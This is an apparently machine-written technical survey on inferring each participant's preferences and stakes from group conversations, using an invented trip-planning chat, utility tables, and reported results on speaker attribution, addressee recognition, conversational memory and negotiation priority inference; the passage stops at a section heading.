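# Inferring each participant's stakes and preferences from a group conversation

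## What must be inferred, and what a conversation shows

Preference inference from group conversation means using what several people say to one another about a decision to work out what each of them wants. An AI system has to do this when it summarises a meeting, advises a committee or mediates a dispute. The input is a single transcript with everyone's messages in order of arrival. The output is a separate estimate for each participant, meaning each person (or agent standing for a person) whose preferences bear on the decision. An issue is one matter the group must settle, such as the date, and an option is one way of settling it. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one participant. A complete estimate covers the participant's goals, the priority they give to each issue, how strongly they prefer one option to another, their stake in the outcome as a whole, and their reservation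 value, which is the lowest utility at which they would rather agree than walk away. A statement such as "The group prefers the coast" is inadequate for this task, even if it summarises the meeting fairly, because it omits anyone who prefers the hills.

*Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data* (Lim, Sato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of converting a short chat into tables. Three people, A, B and C, choose a restaurant, and the tables record, for each person and each restaurant, who first suggested it, whether the person likes it and why. A ends the chat by going along with the others' choice, but the tables still mark A as neutral towards that restaurant and positive towards the one A had wanted.

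Most research on group conversation has not tried to infer participants' stakes or preferences. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (Sapkota, Shah and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 70 articles and divides a participant's state of mind into emotion, engagement, personality and the kind of act each utterance performs, such as asking or stating. These categories do not include preferences between outcomes. Negotiation research does focus on preferences, but most of its data come from pairs. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen data sets and classes four as having more than two parties. Those four hold 566 of more than 20,000 dialogues, and 500 of the 566 are chats from *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), in which groups solve a logic puzzle. Because the puzzle has a right answer, the members' differences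 are almost entirely in their beliefs rather than their preferences.

### Positions and interests

People usually ask for things and rarely state their priorities. A participant's open request is a position, and the reason for it is an interest. *Interests versus Positions* (2021), from the University of Utah's Environmental Dispute Resolution Program, calls interests the "why" and positions the "what" or "how".

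*Constructive Conflict*, by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925), gives the standard example. In a small room of the Harvard Library, Follett wanted the window shut and another reader wanted it open. Follett only wanted to avoid the north wind, and the other reader only wanted more air, so they opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. A system that recorded only the two positions would report a deadlock and might propose a half-open window, which would leave Follett in a draught and give the other reader too little air.

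A stated position can mislead about how much someone wants as well as why they want it. In a Massachusetts wage dispute that Follett describes, the lowest-paid workers earned about eight or nine dollars a week, and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. The employers learned nothing from this demand about what the workers really thought they should have. Follett adds that people sometimes hide a motive deliberately and sometimes do not know it themselves. When they do not know it, they will not state it in the conversation, even if they are sincere.

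### Four colleagues plan a trip

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are planning a team trip in a group chat and must agree on the date, the place and the cost per person in euros.

| Turn | Participant | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Time to settle the team trip. I'd love the coast this year, we always end up in the hills. |
| 2 | Ben | Which weekend? I can't do the 5th of June, my sister is getting married. |
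| 3 | Ana | The 12th, then. There's a house right on the beach, I'll send pictures. |
| 4 | Chloe | What would it cost? |
| 5 | Ana | 300 each for two nights. The lodge in the hills is 180, but I'd be sad to go back there. |
| 6 | Chloe | 300 is too much for me. Can we stay near 200? |
| 7 | Ben | Works for me, if we keep the 12th. |
| 8 | Ana | Found a smaller place two streets from the beach, 220 each. |
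| 9 | Ana | So the 12th, the coast, 220 each. All good? |
| 10 | Dev | fine |

Ana sends half the messages and writes 72 of the 110 words. Dev writes one word, and 12 June is his daughter's birthday.

Because the case is invented, the true preferences can simply stand next to the transcript. The usual way to write them down is an additive utility function:

**U(deal) = sum over issues of (issue weight × value of the chosen option)**

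The weights express priority and add up to 1 for each participant. The values run from 0 for the worst option on an issue to 1 for the best.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of date | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight of place | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight of cost | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value of 12 June | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of 19 June | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
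| Value of the coast | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of 220 euros | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Utility of 12 June, coast, 220 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Utility of 19 June, coast, 220 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Reservation value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Of the remaining options, 5 June is worth 0.5 to Dev and 0 to the others, and the hills are worth 1 to Ben and 0 to the others. All four value 180 euros at 1 and 300 euros at 0. Dev's utility for the deal in turn 9 is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.34. Moving the trip by one week to 19 June would raise his utility to 0.94 and lower each of the others' by 0.06 or less, but nobody in the chat mentions that date.

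Ben and Dev have the same priorities, but their preferences between the dates differ in strength. The strength of a preference between two dates is the date weight times the difference in value. Ben prefers 12 June to 19 June by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, while Dev prefers 19 June to 12 June by 0.60.

Weights also depend on which options are available. Nearly all of Ben's 0.6 for the date comes from 5 June, the day of the wedding. Once the group drops that day, his weight for the date is only 0.06, the difference between the two later weekends, against 0.2 for place and 0.2 for cost. Rescaled to add up to 1, his weight for the date falls to 0.13, while Dev's stays at 0.6. An estimate of someone's priorities therefore goes out of date when the options change, even if the person has not.

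The reservation value comes from outside the conversation. *BATNA*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard, derives it from the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is the best outcome a person can expect if the talks fail. Here the alternative is staying at home. At 300 euros, Chloe's utility for the coast on 12 June would be 0.40, below her reservation value of 0.5, so she would not come. Dev would come, though unhappily, because his utility of 0.34 is just above his reservation value of 0.3.

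Thresholds can rule out almost every possible deal. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same additive form for six simulated parties, all played by GPT-4.1, who bargain over a sports facility. Of 720 possible deals, 21 satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and three satisfied all six. The paper's method assumes that the parties talk sincerely, and it estimates how they value the options but not their reservation values. Without those thresholds, even a system with perfect weights could recommend a deal that somebody will refuse.

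### What the formula leaves out

An additive model assumes that the value of one option does not depend on the others. Ito, Hattori and Klein (2007), in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, object that engineers negotiating over a car's design cannot just add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine, since the two have to work together. A team trip has a milder version of this problem. A beach may be worth a great deal in June and nothing in November, so no single value for "coast" is right. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) presents the additive form alongside a more general one that can express any dependence between issues, but more general models need more evidence. With three dates, two places and three costs, an additive model has eight option values to learn for each participant, while a model that gives every combination its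 own value has eighteen, and ten short messages will hardly support even the eight.

The formula also leaves out how much each person has at stake. Everyone's weights add up to 1 and everyone's values stop at 1, so the scale has the same range for a person whose job depends on the trip as for a person who just expects a pleasant weekend. We can safely compare Dev's 0.60 with Ben's 0.06 only if we also assume that the full range matters about as much to both of them.

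### What the transcript states, implies and cannot reveal

The chat includes explicit statements that Ben cannot travel on 5 June, that Chloe finds 300 euros too much, and that Ana would love the coast. These are positions and constraints, and only Ben's comes with a reason.

The participants imply their priorities rather than state them. All five of Ana's messages mention the coast, the beach or the hills. Both of Chloe's are about money. Ben's first question is about the weekend, and he makes his consent in turn 7 conditional on it, so a reader would rightly guess that the date matters most to him. His position is 12 June, but his interest is the wedding, and 19 June would serve that interest too. The same reader would probably miss this and guess that he is attached to the 12th.

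Some facts can't be inferred from the conversation. Chloe's "too much for me" could be a limit or an opening bid, and nothing anyone writes shows that Ben likes the hills. The most important case is Dev's. A colleague who shared his views on place and cost but loved 12 June would have a utility of 0.94 for the deal, and could have typed the same "fine". A sound estimate of Dev's utility is therefore a wide range instead of a number. The deal suits Dev least, yet he is the only participant on record as accepting all of it, because only he answered Ana's "All good?"

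Lim and colleagues measured how well a language model handles facts at these different depths. They used 47 real chats on LINE, a Japanese messaging service, in which groups of three to five friends picked a restaurant. Each group then had to go there and prove it with photographs and transaction records. The researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when items are missed or invented, to compare GPT-5's tables with those of experts in travel behaviour.

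| What GPT-5 had to extract | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and which restaurants came up | 1.00 |
| Who first suggested each restaurant | 0.99 |
| How each person felt about each restaurant | 0.82 |
| How agreeably each person responded to others | 0.41 |
| The reasons behind each person's view | 0.38 |

Changing the prompt made little difference to these figures. GPT-5 tended to overestimate how positive attitudes were, reading 9.7 per cent of the neutral ones as positive but only 3.5 per cent of the positive ones as neutral. This tendency could lead it to misread a message like Dev's. The study tested the model against experts' reading of the chats, not the friends' own account of what they wanted, so the model and the experts could agree about someone like Dev and both be wrong.

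### Why a group is harder than a pair

A reply between two people has only one possible recipient, but in a group a system must infer whom each utterance addresses, as *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) points out. Under the annotation guidelines in *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (2025), the recipient may be someone the writer names, someone whom only the context identifies, or several people at once, and a message that mentions a person need not be meant for that person. For example, if Ben's "Works for me" answers Chloe, he has accepted a budget near 200 euros, but if it answers Ana, he has accepted the coast, which he does not prefer. Speakers also voice one another's goals, as in "My husband needs the bathroom", an example from *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024), on robots that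 talk with patients and their companions. A system that misses this records the preference under the wrong person. Group chats are also disorderly. *Online Interactions*, a study of text chat in education, describes unanswered questions, unclear references and several topics running at once in groups as small as four.

People in a group also adapt to one another in public, so their messages are not independent reports. In Lim and colleagues' scheme, one reason for backing a restaurant is that everyone else can accept it. GPT-5 recognised that reason in 36.7 per cent of cases, compared with 70.8 per cent for scheduling constraints, which people tend to state explicitly. Whom people adapt to seems to vary with group size. In experiments by Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), members of five-person groups were influenced most by those they interacted with, and members of ten-person groups by the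 dominant speaker. If three colleagues echoed Ana's support for the coast, the transcript would contain four statements in its favour but perhaps only one independent preference.

Finally, the evidence is thin, especially where a system needs it most. Each added participant reduces the airtime of the others and weakens the small signals of attention that listeners give, which *ChatMuse* (2026) discusses as the many minds problem. Faces and gestures are also less help in a larger group. According to *The prevalence of dyads in social life*, people read each other's mental states most easily in pairs, because a member of a larger group has to attend to everyone else at once. A written chat has no faces to read. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) instructs a facilitating model to notice when one participant writes 50-word paragraphs and another writes "ok", and to ask the brief one for reasons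 instead of assuming real agreement. This is a prompt instruction, not a measured result, but it directs the model's effort to the participant who has revealed least.

The 500 puzzle-solving chats of Karadzhov and colleagues averaged about three participants and 28 messages, or about nine messages of about nine words from each participant. These averages overstate how much people write in an ordinary group chat, because the researchers had discarded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active participants.

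## Working out who said what, and to whom

Speaker attribution means deciding which participant made a statement or holds a view. When each participant writes only a few messages, crediting one message to the wrong person can spoil an estimate of someone's stakes or preferences. A chat app does part of the attribution by putting a name beside each message. In a spoken meeting, a system starts with only sound, so it must first separate the voices and label each turn with a speaker. In both settings, it must then determine whom each turn addresses, what words like "we" refer to, and whose view the turn expresses, and store that view under the right name.

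### Separating voices and labelling turns

A common way to process audio is to run three programs in sequence. A diarization program marks which stretches of the recording belong to the same voice, a speech recogniser writes down the words, and a language model reads the labelled transcript. In *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested several such combinations on clips that mostly last one to three minutes. To calculate the error rate, they joined all the words the software gave to each speaker, matched the software's speakers to the real ones in whichever way produced the fewest errors, and counted the wrong words. A correctly transcribed word therefore counts as an error if the software gives it to the wrong speaker. The best open combination's error rate was 16 per cent on two-person dialogues, 38 per cent on business meetings and 60 per cent on noisy dinner parties recorded with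 distant microphones.

The direction of a sound can help identify the speaker when several people share a room. In *BEARING* (2026), simply choosing the person in the nearest seat identified the right speaker 73.9 per cent of the time across three sets of recordings, compared with 53.9 per cent for a model relying on vision.

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-4o write questions about the clips, and 12,873 remained after people checked them. Some ask for a fact that one of the speakers mentioned. Others ask whether the same person made two particular statements, so guessing gets about half of these right.

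| What the language model received | Facts mentioned | Same speaker or not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript with speaker labels (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Transcript from a commercial service (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Transcript from open software (Mistral, 24B) | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| The audio itself (Qwen3-Omni, 30B) | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The top row is the most informative. That model was given the full transcript with speaker labels and still did little better than a coin toss at matching speakers. The weakness therefore lay in how small language models used the labels, not in speech recognition. The setting was also fairly easy, because more than half of the questions came from two-person conversations.

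### Guessing the speaker from the words

Larger models have since done much better at matching speakers, but partly by relying on the words instead of the voices. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 887 clips with about four speakers each. In one task, the model hears a conversation, is given one line from it, and must pick another line by the same speaker from five options. The researchers also made a second version of each clip, with one line re-spoken in a clone of another participant's voice. The words and their order stay the same, but the right answer changes. A model that ignores the voices will give the same answer to both versions, so it must get at least one wrong.

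| Model | Original clip right (%) | Both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o audio | 80.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30B | 59.5 | 8.6 |
| A2R (Qwen3-Omni with extra training) | 91.6 | 70.8 |
| Random choice | 20.0 | 4.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 20 models, scored nearly perfectly on the originals but failed about half the pairs. It had often answered by judging who would plausibly say such a thing. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites an earlier test that supports this explanation, in which models became less accurate about conversational roles when researchers hid the characters' identities.

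This shortcut is especially harmful for inferring preferences, because its mistakes tend to confirm the system's existing estimates. Suppose the four colleagues were planning their trip aloud, and Ana answered Chloe with "You're right, 300 is too much." A model that identifies speakers by content could attribute that line to Chloe, who has been talking about money. It would then become more confident in its estimate of Chloe's preferences and miss Ana's concession.

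Training can reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues built A2R by training Qwen3-Omni on about 60,000 questions, many about clips with swapped voices, and rewarding it for writing a transcript with correct speaker tags before it answered. They also tested it on 50 recordings of human speakers in which two people describe what they like and one of them then asks about his or her own preference. Qwen3-Omni answered 50 per cent correctly, which is chance, and A2R answered 98 per cent correctly. Two people in a scripted exchange are much easier to tell apart than a large group of colleagues, but the test isolates a step that preference estimates depend on, matching a voice to the preference it stated.

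### Finding the addressee

Even when every turn has the correct name on it, the reader still has to work out whom the speaker was answering. Language models had trouble with this from the start. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* reports that in a 2023 test, ChatGPT's and GPT-4's results on group conversation depended on how the prompt laid out the interaction. It also reports that a 2024 test found models particularly unreliable when speakers didn't say whom they were addressing.

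Speakers often leave it implicit whom they are addressing. Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, annotated 387 turns of relaxed three-person talk in Japanese and found that only 75 singled out one listener. GPT-4o's accuracy was 80.9 per cent, but always answering "nobody in particular" would have scored 80.6. GPT-4o found the right person in just 9 of the 75 turns. It succeeded when one speaker asked another by name for an opinion, but failed when a speaker remarked that two districts of Nagoya are rather far apart, a comment meant for the participant who had been about to recommend Nagoya.

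*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results with newer models and four-person design meetings in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the addressee of 55.7 per cent of 4,051 utterances, compared with 47.6 per cent for always answering "the group". A simple classifier that used the speaker, the previous speaker, the sentence length and words such as "you" did slightly better, at 56.4 per cent. On a smaller set of 347 utterances, Gemini scored 61.4 per cent and people watching the video scored 66.6 per cent. Those people were not native English speakers, so native speakers may score higher.

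The earlier conversation mattered most. Without it, Gemini's score on the smaller set fell from 61.4 to 38.3 per cent, while removing the sound changed the score very little. Labels showing where the speaker was looking added 2.7 points. *BEARING* likewise found that a transcript alone scored within about a point of any richer input on this task. A system working from a written chat therefore loses less here than one might expect, provided it also reads the preceding messages.

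Some cases have no clear answer. Fukuda and colleagues cite figures showing that even trained annotators who could consult the whole meeting agreed only moderately about who was being addressed. A system should therefore keep both readings of a doubtful reply until later evidence settles it, because a wrong choice can lead to further errors.

Ben's "Works for me" answered Chloe's request to stay near 200 euros. A system that mistakenly links it to Ana's offer of the beach house might raise his value for the coast from 0 to 1. Its estimate of his utility for the deal in turn 9 would then rise from 0.74 to 0.94, the same as Ana's, and his liking for the hills would become even harder to discover.

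The same link distorts the estimate for Chloe, although she didn't write the message. Her request now appears to have no support, and she says nothing more about money, so the system could easily conclude that she has let the matter drop. On the correct reading, Ben backed her, Ana found a place at 220, and Chloe stopped mentioning money because she had most of what she had asked for.

Suppose the system lowers Chloe's weight for cost from 0.6 to 0.2 and gives date and place 0.4 each. If the smaller place then becomes unavailable, the system might return to the house at 300 euros, predicting a utility of 0.80 for her. Her real utility is 0.40, and she would stay at home.

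### "I", "we" and "what she said"

Resolving "I" only requires the correct speaker label. "We" is harder because it can refer to the group while the preference belongs to one person. When Chloe asks "Can we stay near 200?", everybody would be paying, but the limit is hers. Ana's "we always end up in the hills" describes the whole team's past trips, but only Ana has complained about them. A system that assumed each "we" expressed a shared preference would attribute a tight budget and a dislike of the hills to all four colleagues.

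When someone states a preference by referring to another person's words, the preference depends on whose words they mean. If Dev had written "what she said" after turn 8, he might have meant Ana, and so backed the coast at 220 euros, or Chloe, and so backed a limit near 200.

Group decisions are also hard to attribute, because one person usually announces them. *SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for group chats and includes the instructions for the model that writes its records. Under these instructions, the model records "I would rather X" as a personal preference and "X is settled" as a group decision, whoever says it. Phrases such as "so we agreed" also mark a group decision.

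The rule stops a system from recording a joint decision as the personal preference of whoever summed it up. It also lets a confident speaker cause the system to record a consensus that may not exist. If Ana had ended turn 9 with "then it's settled" instead of "All good?", the system would have recorded a decision by all four before Dev had written anything. The instructions tell the model to note members who differ from a group norm, but only where the conversation gives evidence of it, and there is no such evidence about Dev.

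### From the sentence to the view

The speaker of a sentence may not hold the view it expresses. Suppose Ben writes, "'We always end up in the hills', as Ana would say. I never minded." The sentence is Ben's, but he attributes the complaint to Ana, so recording it as his would misstate his preference.

Speakers also report other people's preferences. If Ana writes "Dev's fine with the 12th, I asked him", her message is evidence of what Dev wants, but it is weaker than his own word, since Ana wants the trip settled and may have heard what she hoped to hear. The problem is larger when someone speaks for a group, such as a manager for a team or one parent for both, because the speaker claims to express several people's wishes in a single sentence.

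Zheng and colleagues handle this by giving each record a source (the person who supplied the information) and an owner (the person it is about). For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. Bob's supposed agreement would end up under Alice's name if the record had no owner, and would look like something Bob had said himself if it had no source.

Filing facts under the right person made a large difference in one test of memory software, which condenses long conversations into short stored facts. For *SocialMemBench*, Owolabi (2026) had a language model write chats for 43 fictional groups of 4 to 30 people, ran the chats through memory software, and then asked questions about them. Owolabi found that the software tended to turn "Sarah said X about Mike" into a fact about Sarah. On questions about who had expressed a view, four existing products scored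 between 0.25 and 0.46 out of 1. A version that filed each fact under the person it described scored 0.78, with the same model answering the questions.

Searching the original messages, with no stored facts, did slightly better, at 0.82. The names were in the chat, but the four products lost them while condensing it.

Condensing can also erase disagreement. Owolabi also built a version that explicitly records who dissented from a group decision. It scored 0.70 on questions about such decisions, while the existing products scored 0.57 to 0.62. The chats were artificial and the answering model, GPT-4o-mini, was weak, so the gaps between the designs are more informative than the scores.

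### Storing the words and the conclusions separately

Longer histories make this harder. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues tested memory systems on simulated group conversations, with 745 questions about 120,000 messages. The best system answered 46.0 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 27.1 per cent of those that depended on information that had changed. BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks messages by the words they share with the question, matched or beat most of the purpose-built systems.

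SpeakerMem-R1, the system by Zheng and colleagues, combines the two approaches. One store holds each message word for word with its speaker, time and channel. No language model touches it, so nothing can go missing in a paraphrase. The other store holds conclusions that a language model has drawn from the messages, in four groups:

- a person's own facts, stances and habits
- what others have observed about that person
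- events and decisions involving several people
- the group's norms, shared views and exceptions

Each conclusion points back to the messages that support it. When something changes, the system adds a new record and links it to the old one instead of overwriting it. If a question concerns everybody, the system looks up each person on the member list separately. If it finds nothing about someone, it gives them an explicit empty row. This keeps in people like Dev, whom an ordinary search would probably leave out because he has written so little that could match a query.

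The researchers removed one part at a time and measured what percentage of questions the system still answered correctly. Besides the two sets of questions above, they used EverMemBench, which covers workplace conversations.

| Version of SpeakerMem-R1 | SocialMemBench | GroupMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2 | 47.9 | 61.9 |
| Without conclusions about the group | 65.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
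| Without conclusions about individuals | 63.7 | 41.1 | 54.9 |
| Without any conclusions | 54.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 |
| Without the original messages | 42.6 | 33.2 | 38.3 |

Losing the original messages lowered scores the most on all three, by 15 to 27 points. The conclusions are useful when added to the record, but they are a poor replacement for it. On GroupMemBench, conclusions about the group helped only when the system also had conclusions about individuals.

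SpeakerMem-R1's advantage over BM25, a plain word search, is less consistent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 47.9 per cent on GroupMemBench and BM25 scored 44.6 per cent, but with GPT-5.6-luna BM25 led by 46.2 per cent to 42.7.

A more serious limit is that systems are much worse at collecting everyone's views, which a mediator needs, than at identifying who holds a known view. On SocialMemBench, SpeakerMem-R1 correctly named who had expressed a given view in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. On another 22 questions, which asked for the position of every member of a group, it got one or two right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got only four right when given the entire chat. These answers were marked either right or wrong, so a mistake about one member could make the whole answer wrong, which explains part of the drop. But Owolabi gave credit for each member whose position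 was correct, and no system in that test scored above 0.15 either. There are too few questions for the ranking of systems to mean much, but the scores are consistently low.

### Mistakes in use, and correcting them

Similar errors occur when several people share an assistant designed for one user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such cases. In homes, care settings and shared cars, assistants attributed one person's history to another and tailored their answers to it. Some merged several participants' beliefs into one. Others mistook a bystander with a similar voice for the main user, so the bystander's words changed a request or gave access to private information. The review includes laboratory tests and prototypes as well as products, so it shows which failures happen but not how often.

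Participants are in the best position to catch a wrong label, as long as they see it while they still remember the exchange. If a meeting tool displays its transcript live, Ben can point out that a line labeled as his was Chloe's. The system then has to correct the label and revise any conclusions it may already have drawn from the line about either of them. The pointers in SpeakerMem-R1 would let a system find those conclusions and work them out again, although Zheng and colleagues assume that speaker labels are correct from the start. When someone makes a correction aloud, such as "that was me", the system also has to identify who said it before it can use the correction.

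## Inferring each participant's priorities from negotiation language

Once a system has matched each message to its sender, it can begin to infer which issues matter most to each person. People rarely state their priorities, so the system has to work out the ranking from what they say they need, the reasons they give, the offers they make and refuse, what they ask for first, and what they concede. In most research on this step, the researchers assign priorities to pairs of negotiators so that they can check the system's guesses.

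### The CaSiNo campsite negotiations

Much of that research uses 1,030 written negotiations that Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) collected for *CaSiNo*. In each negotiation, two participants played campsite neighbours who had to divide three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a priority order for the three items. Each package of the top item was worth 5 points, the middle one 4 and the lowest 3, so the maximum score was 36. Every point earned a cash bonus of 8.33 cents, which gave participants a reason to care about their assigned priorities. Conversations averaged 11.6 messages.

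Researchers treat the assigned order as the ground truth, or correct answer, when they mark a guess. Three items can be ordered in six ways, so a random guess is right about 17 per cent of the time. The task covers only this order, not how strongly someone prefers one item to another.

Priorities are probably easier to infer from these conversations than from an ordinary group chat. Before the talks began, all participants watched a tutorial that advised them to discuss their preferences and explain their needs, and they wrote down a reason for each priority. Their priorities also stayed fixed throughout.

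### When the clues disagree

A sample negotiation from the collection shows that single remarks can mislead. The second camper's true order of priority is food, firewood, water, but this camper first asks for firewood, because the group likes bigger fires, and then calls water "a little important to us too". Two offers follow. In one, the camper would give up all the water for all the food. In the other, the camper would take all the firewood and two packages of food, leaving the neighbour the water and the remaining food.

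| | Food | Firewood | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| True priority | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Times the camper names the item | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Packages the camper claims in the two offers | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Water ties with food if we rank the camper's priorities by number of mentions, because the camper keeps naming water in order to trade it away. The true order comes from counting how many packages of each item the camper claims. Offers are better evidence here because the neighbour could have accepted either of them, whereas the camper could call water important without committing to anything.

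Refusals are harder to interpret. The first camper turned down the swap of all the water for all the food, saying that food was essential to the group's morale. Water was this camper's top priority and food was second, so the refusal was evidence only that food had some value, not that it came first.

The first camper's lowest priority was easy to find, because this camper said outright that the group did not care much for fires. Such statements are rare. Of 4,615 messages that the researchers labelled, 964 claimed a personal need and only 196 said that the speaker could do without something. Another 131 belittled the partner's needs, for example by asking if the partner had help carrying all that firewood. Although that question is about the partner, the speaker probably asks it because they want the firewood.

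### Counting, ranking and prompting

Nazari and colleagues (2015) had people label the messages that stated a preference or made an offer, then estimated priorities from how often each issue came up. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, object that this labelling is expensive, takes expertise and is not available for a live conversation. Counting without labels works poorly. A simple model they trained on the frequencies of 500 common words got the partner's full order of priorities right 28.5 per cent of the time.

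Their own method learns to rank the issues directly from an unfinished conversation. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, reads the messages so far and gives each item a score between 0 and 1. During training, the method compares the items in pairs and applies a penalty to each pair:

**penalty = max(0, 0.3 − (score of the higher-priority item − score of the lower-priority item))**

Suppose a participant ranks food above water. If the model scores them 0.7 and 0.5, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1. If it reverses the scores, the penalty rises to 0.5. The penalty is zero only when food scores at least 0.3 higher than water, so the model learns to keep the scores well apart.

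The campsite talks supplied only 1,548 training examples, so the researchers added 4,074 from *DealOrNoDeal*, a collection of dialogues about dividing books, hats and balls, and replaced those words with food, water and firewood. They also turned the reasons participants had written beforehand into short artificial dialogues. After five messages from the partner, the model trained with this extra data predicted the full order of priorities correctly in 63.6 per cent of cases and the top priority in 82.8 per cent. Without the extra data, the figures were 60.1 and 82.0 per cent.

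A human expert, who was one of the researchers, ranked all three items correctly in 75 per cent of 100 conversations, compared with the model's 66 per cent. Some conversations lacked the necessary information because the pair spent their first messages on small talk, or argued about their top item and hardly mentioned the other two. The model also made mistakes when someone gave up a high-priority item out of sympathy for their partner, which the expert found easier to interpret.

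The model got 68.8 per cent of priority orders right when the two people's interests clashed strongly and 60.3 per cent when there was more room for a trade. The researchers explain the difference by saying that competition makes people state more preferences and offers. If so, a system will have the least information about people's priorities in the conversations where a good trade is easiest to arrange.

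Prompting a general language model requires no training examples. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 complete CaSiNo conversations and asked for the partner's top priority. GPT-4 was right 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for Flan-T5, a small model trained for the task, and 29.2 per cent for always giving the most common answer. For the lowest priority, GPT-4 scored 69.2 per cent (75 in another of the paper's tables) and Flan-T5 again scored 71.7.

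The same researchers also tested the models on simulated job interviews with five issues, including salary, days off and workplace. Flan-T5 identified the recruiter's top priority 20.2 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 19.3 per cent, about the same as the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. GPT-4 gave too few valid answers to score. Success with three camping supplies therefore did not carry over to a negotiation with more issues, even between two people.

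### What the conversation has revealed so far

*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares answers with readers' interpretations instead of the participants' assigned priorities. Graduate students read 395 CaSiNo conversations round by round and marked what each person's priority order appeared to be at that point, with "not given" as a possible answer. Their labels can therefore differ from the order the participant received. GPT-4 matched all three labels 63.3 per cent of the time. Human readers did so 91.1 per cent of the time, well above the 75 per cent that the expert achieved against the assigned orders. The two tests differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that readers can agree closely about what a conversation reveals even when it does not reveal the full order.

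GPT-4 followed an entire conversation without a mistake in only 17.7 per cent of cases, compared with 75.4 per cent for people. The models Chan, Cheng and colleagues tested often named an item before the speaker had revealed one. The form of the question also had a large effect. GPT-4 scored 62.8 per cent when a single prompt asked for the high, medium and low priorities together, 40.0 per cent when it answered three separate questions, and 20.1 per cent when it had to write out a ranking. With separate questions, it could correctly put water first and food last but fail to put firewood in the middle.

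The "not given" answer would be useful in a group, because without it a system would have to make up a ranking of issues for someone as quiet as Dev.

### Newer results on the same data

Cui and Lin (2026) returned to the ranking task in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*. They used a score from the 2022 study that averages accuracy over the partner's first five messages and gives the earliest ones the most weight.

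| Method | What it had to infer | Comparison (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa ranker (2022) | Whole order after five messages | 16.5, random guess | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa ranker (2022) | Whole order, weighted to early messages | 16.6, random guess | 48.7 |
| GPT-4, prompted (2024) | Top priority from the full conversation | 29.2, commonest answer | 79.2 |
| GPT-4, prompted (2024) | What the talk had revealed so far | 91.1, human readers | 63.3 |
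| 70-billion-parameter model, prompted (2026) | Whole order, weighted to early messages | 16.6, random guess | 37.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained (2026) | Whole order, weighted to early messages | 16.6, random guess | 53.8 |

The rows from 2022 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest, since nobody would now choose those models. In the 2026 rows, training on campsite talks helped more than size did, since the large prompted model did worse than both the small trained one and the much smaller RoBERTa. But a team planning a trip doesn't have a thousand similar conversations with known priorities, so a system in its chat would have to rely on prompting. Both 2026 models are also far weaker than the best available by the end of that year, which might well do better.

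In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated a sample of the NegotiationToM conversations, along with two other tests of reasoning about people's thoughts, into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Most of the ten models they tested did better in some languages than in others, so a model that scores well in English may not score well in Japanese.

### Reading one's own priorities into other people

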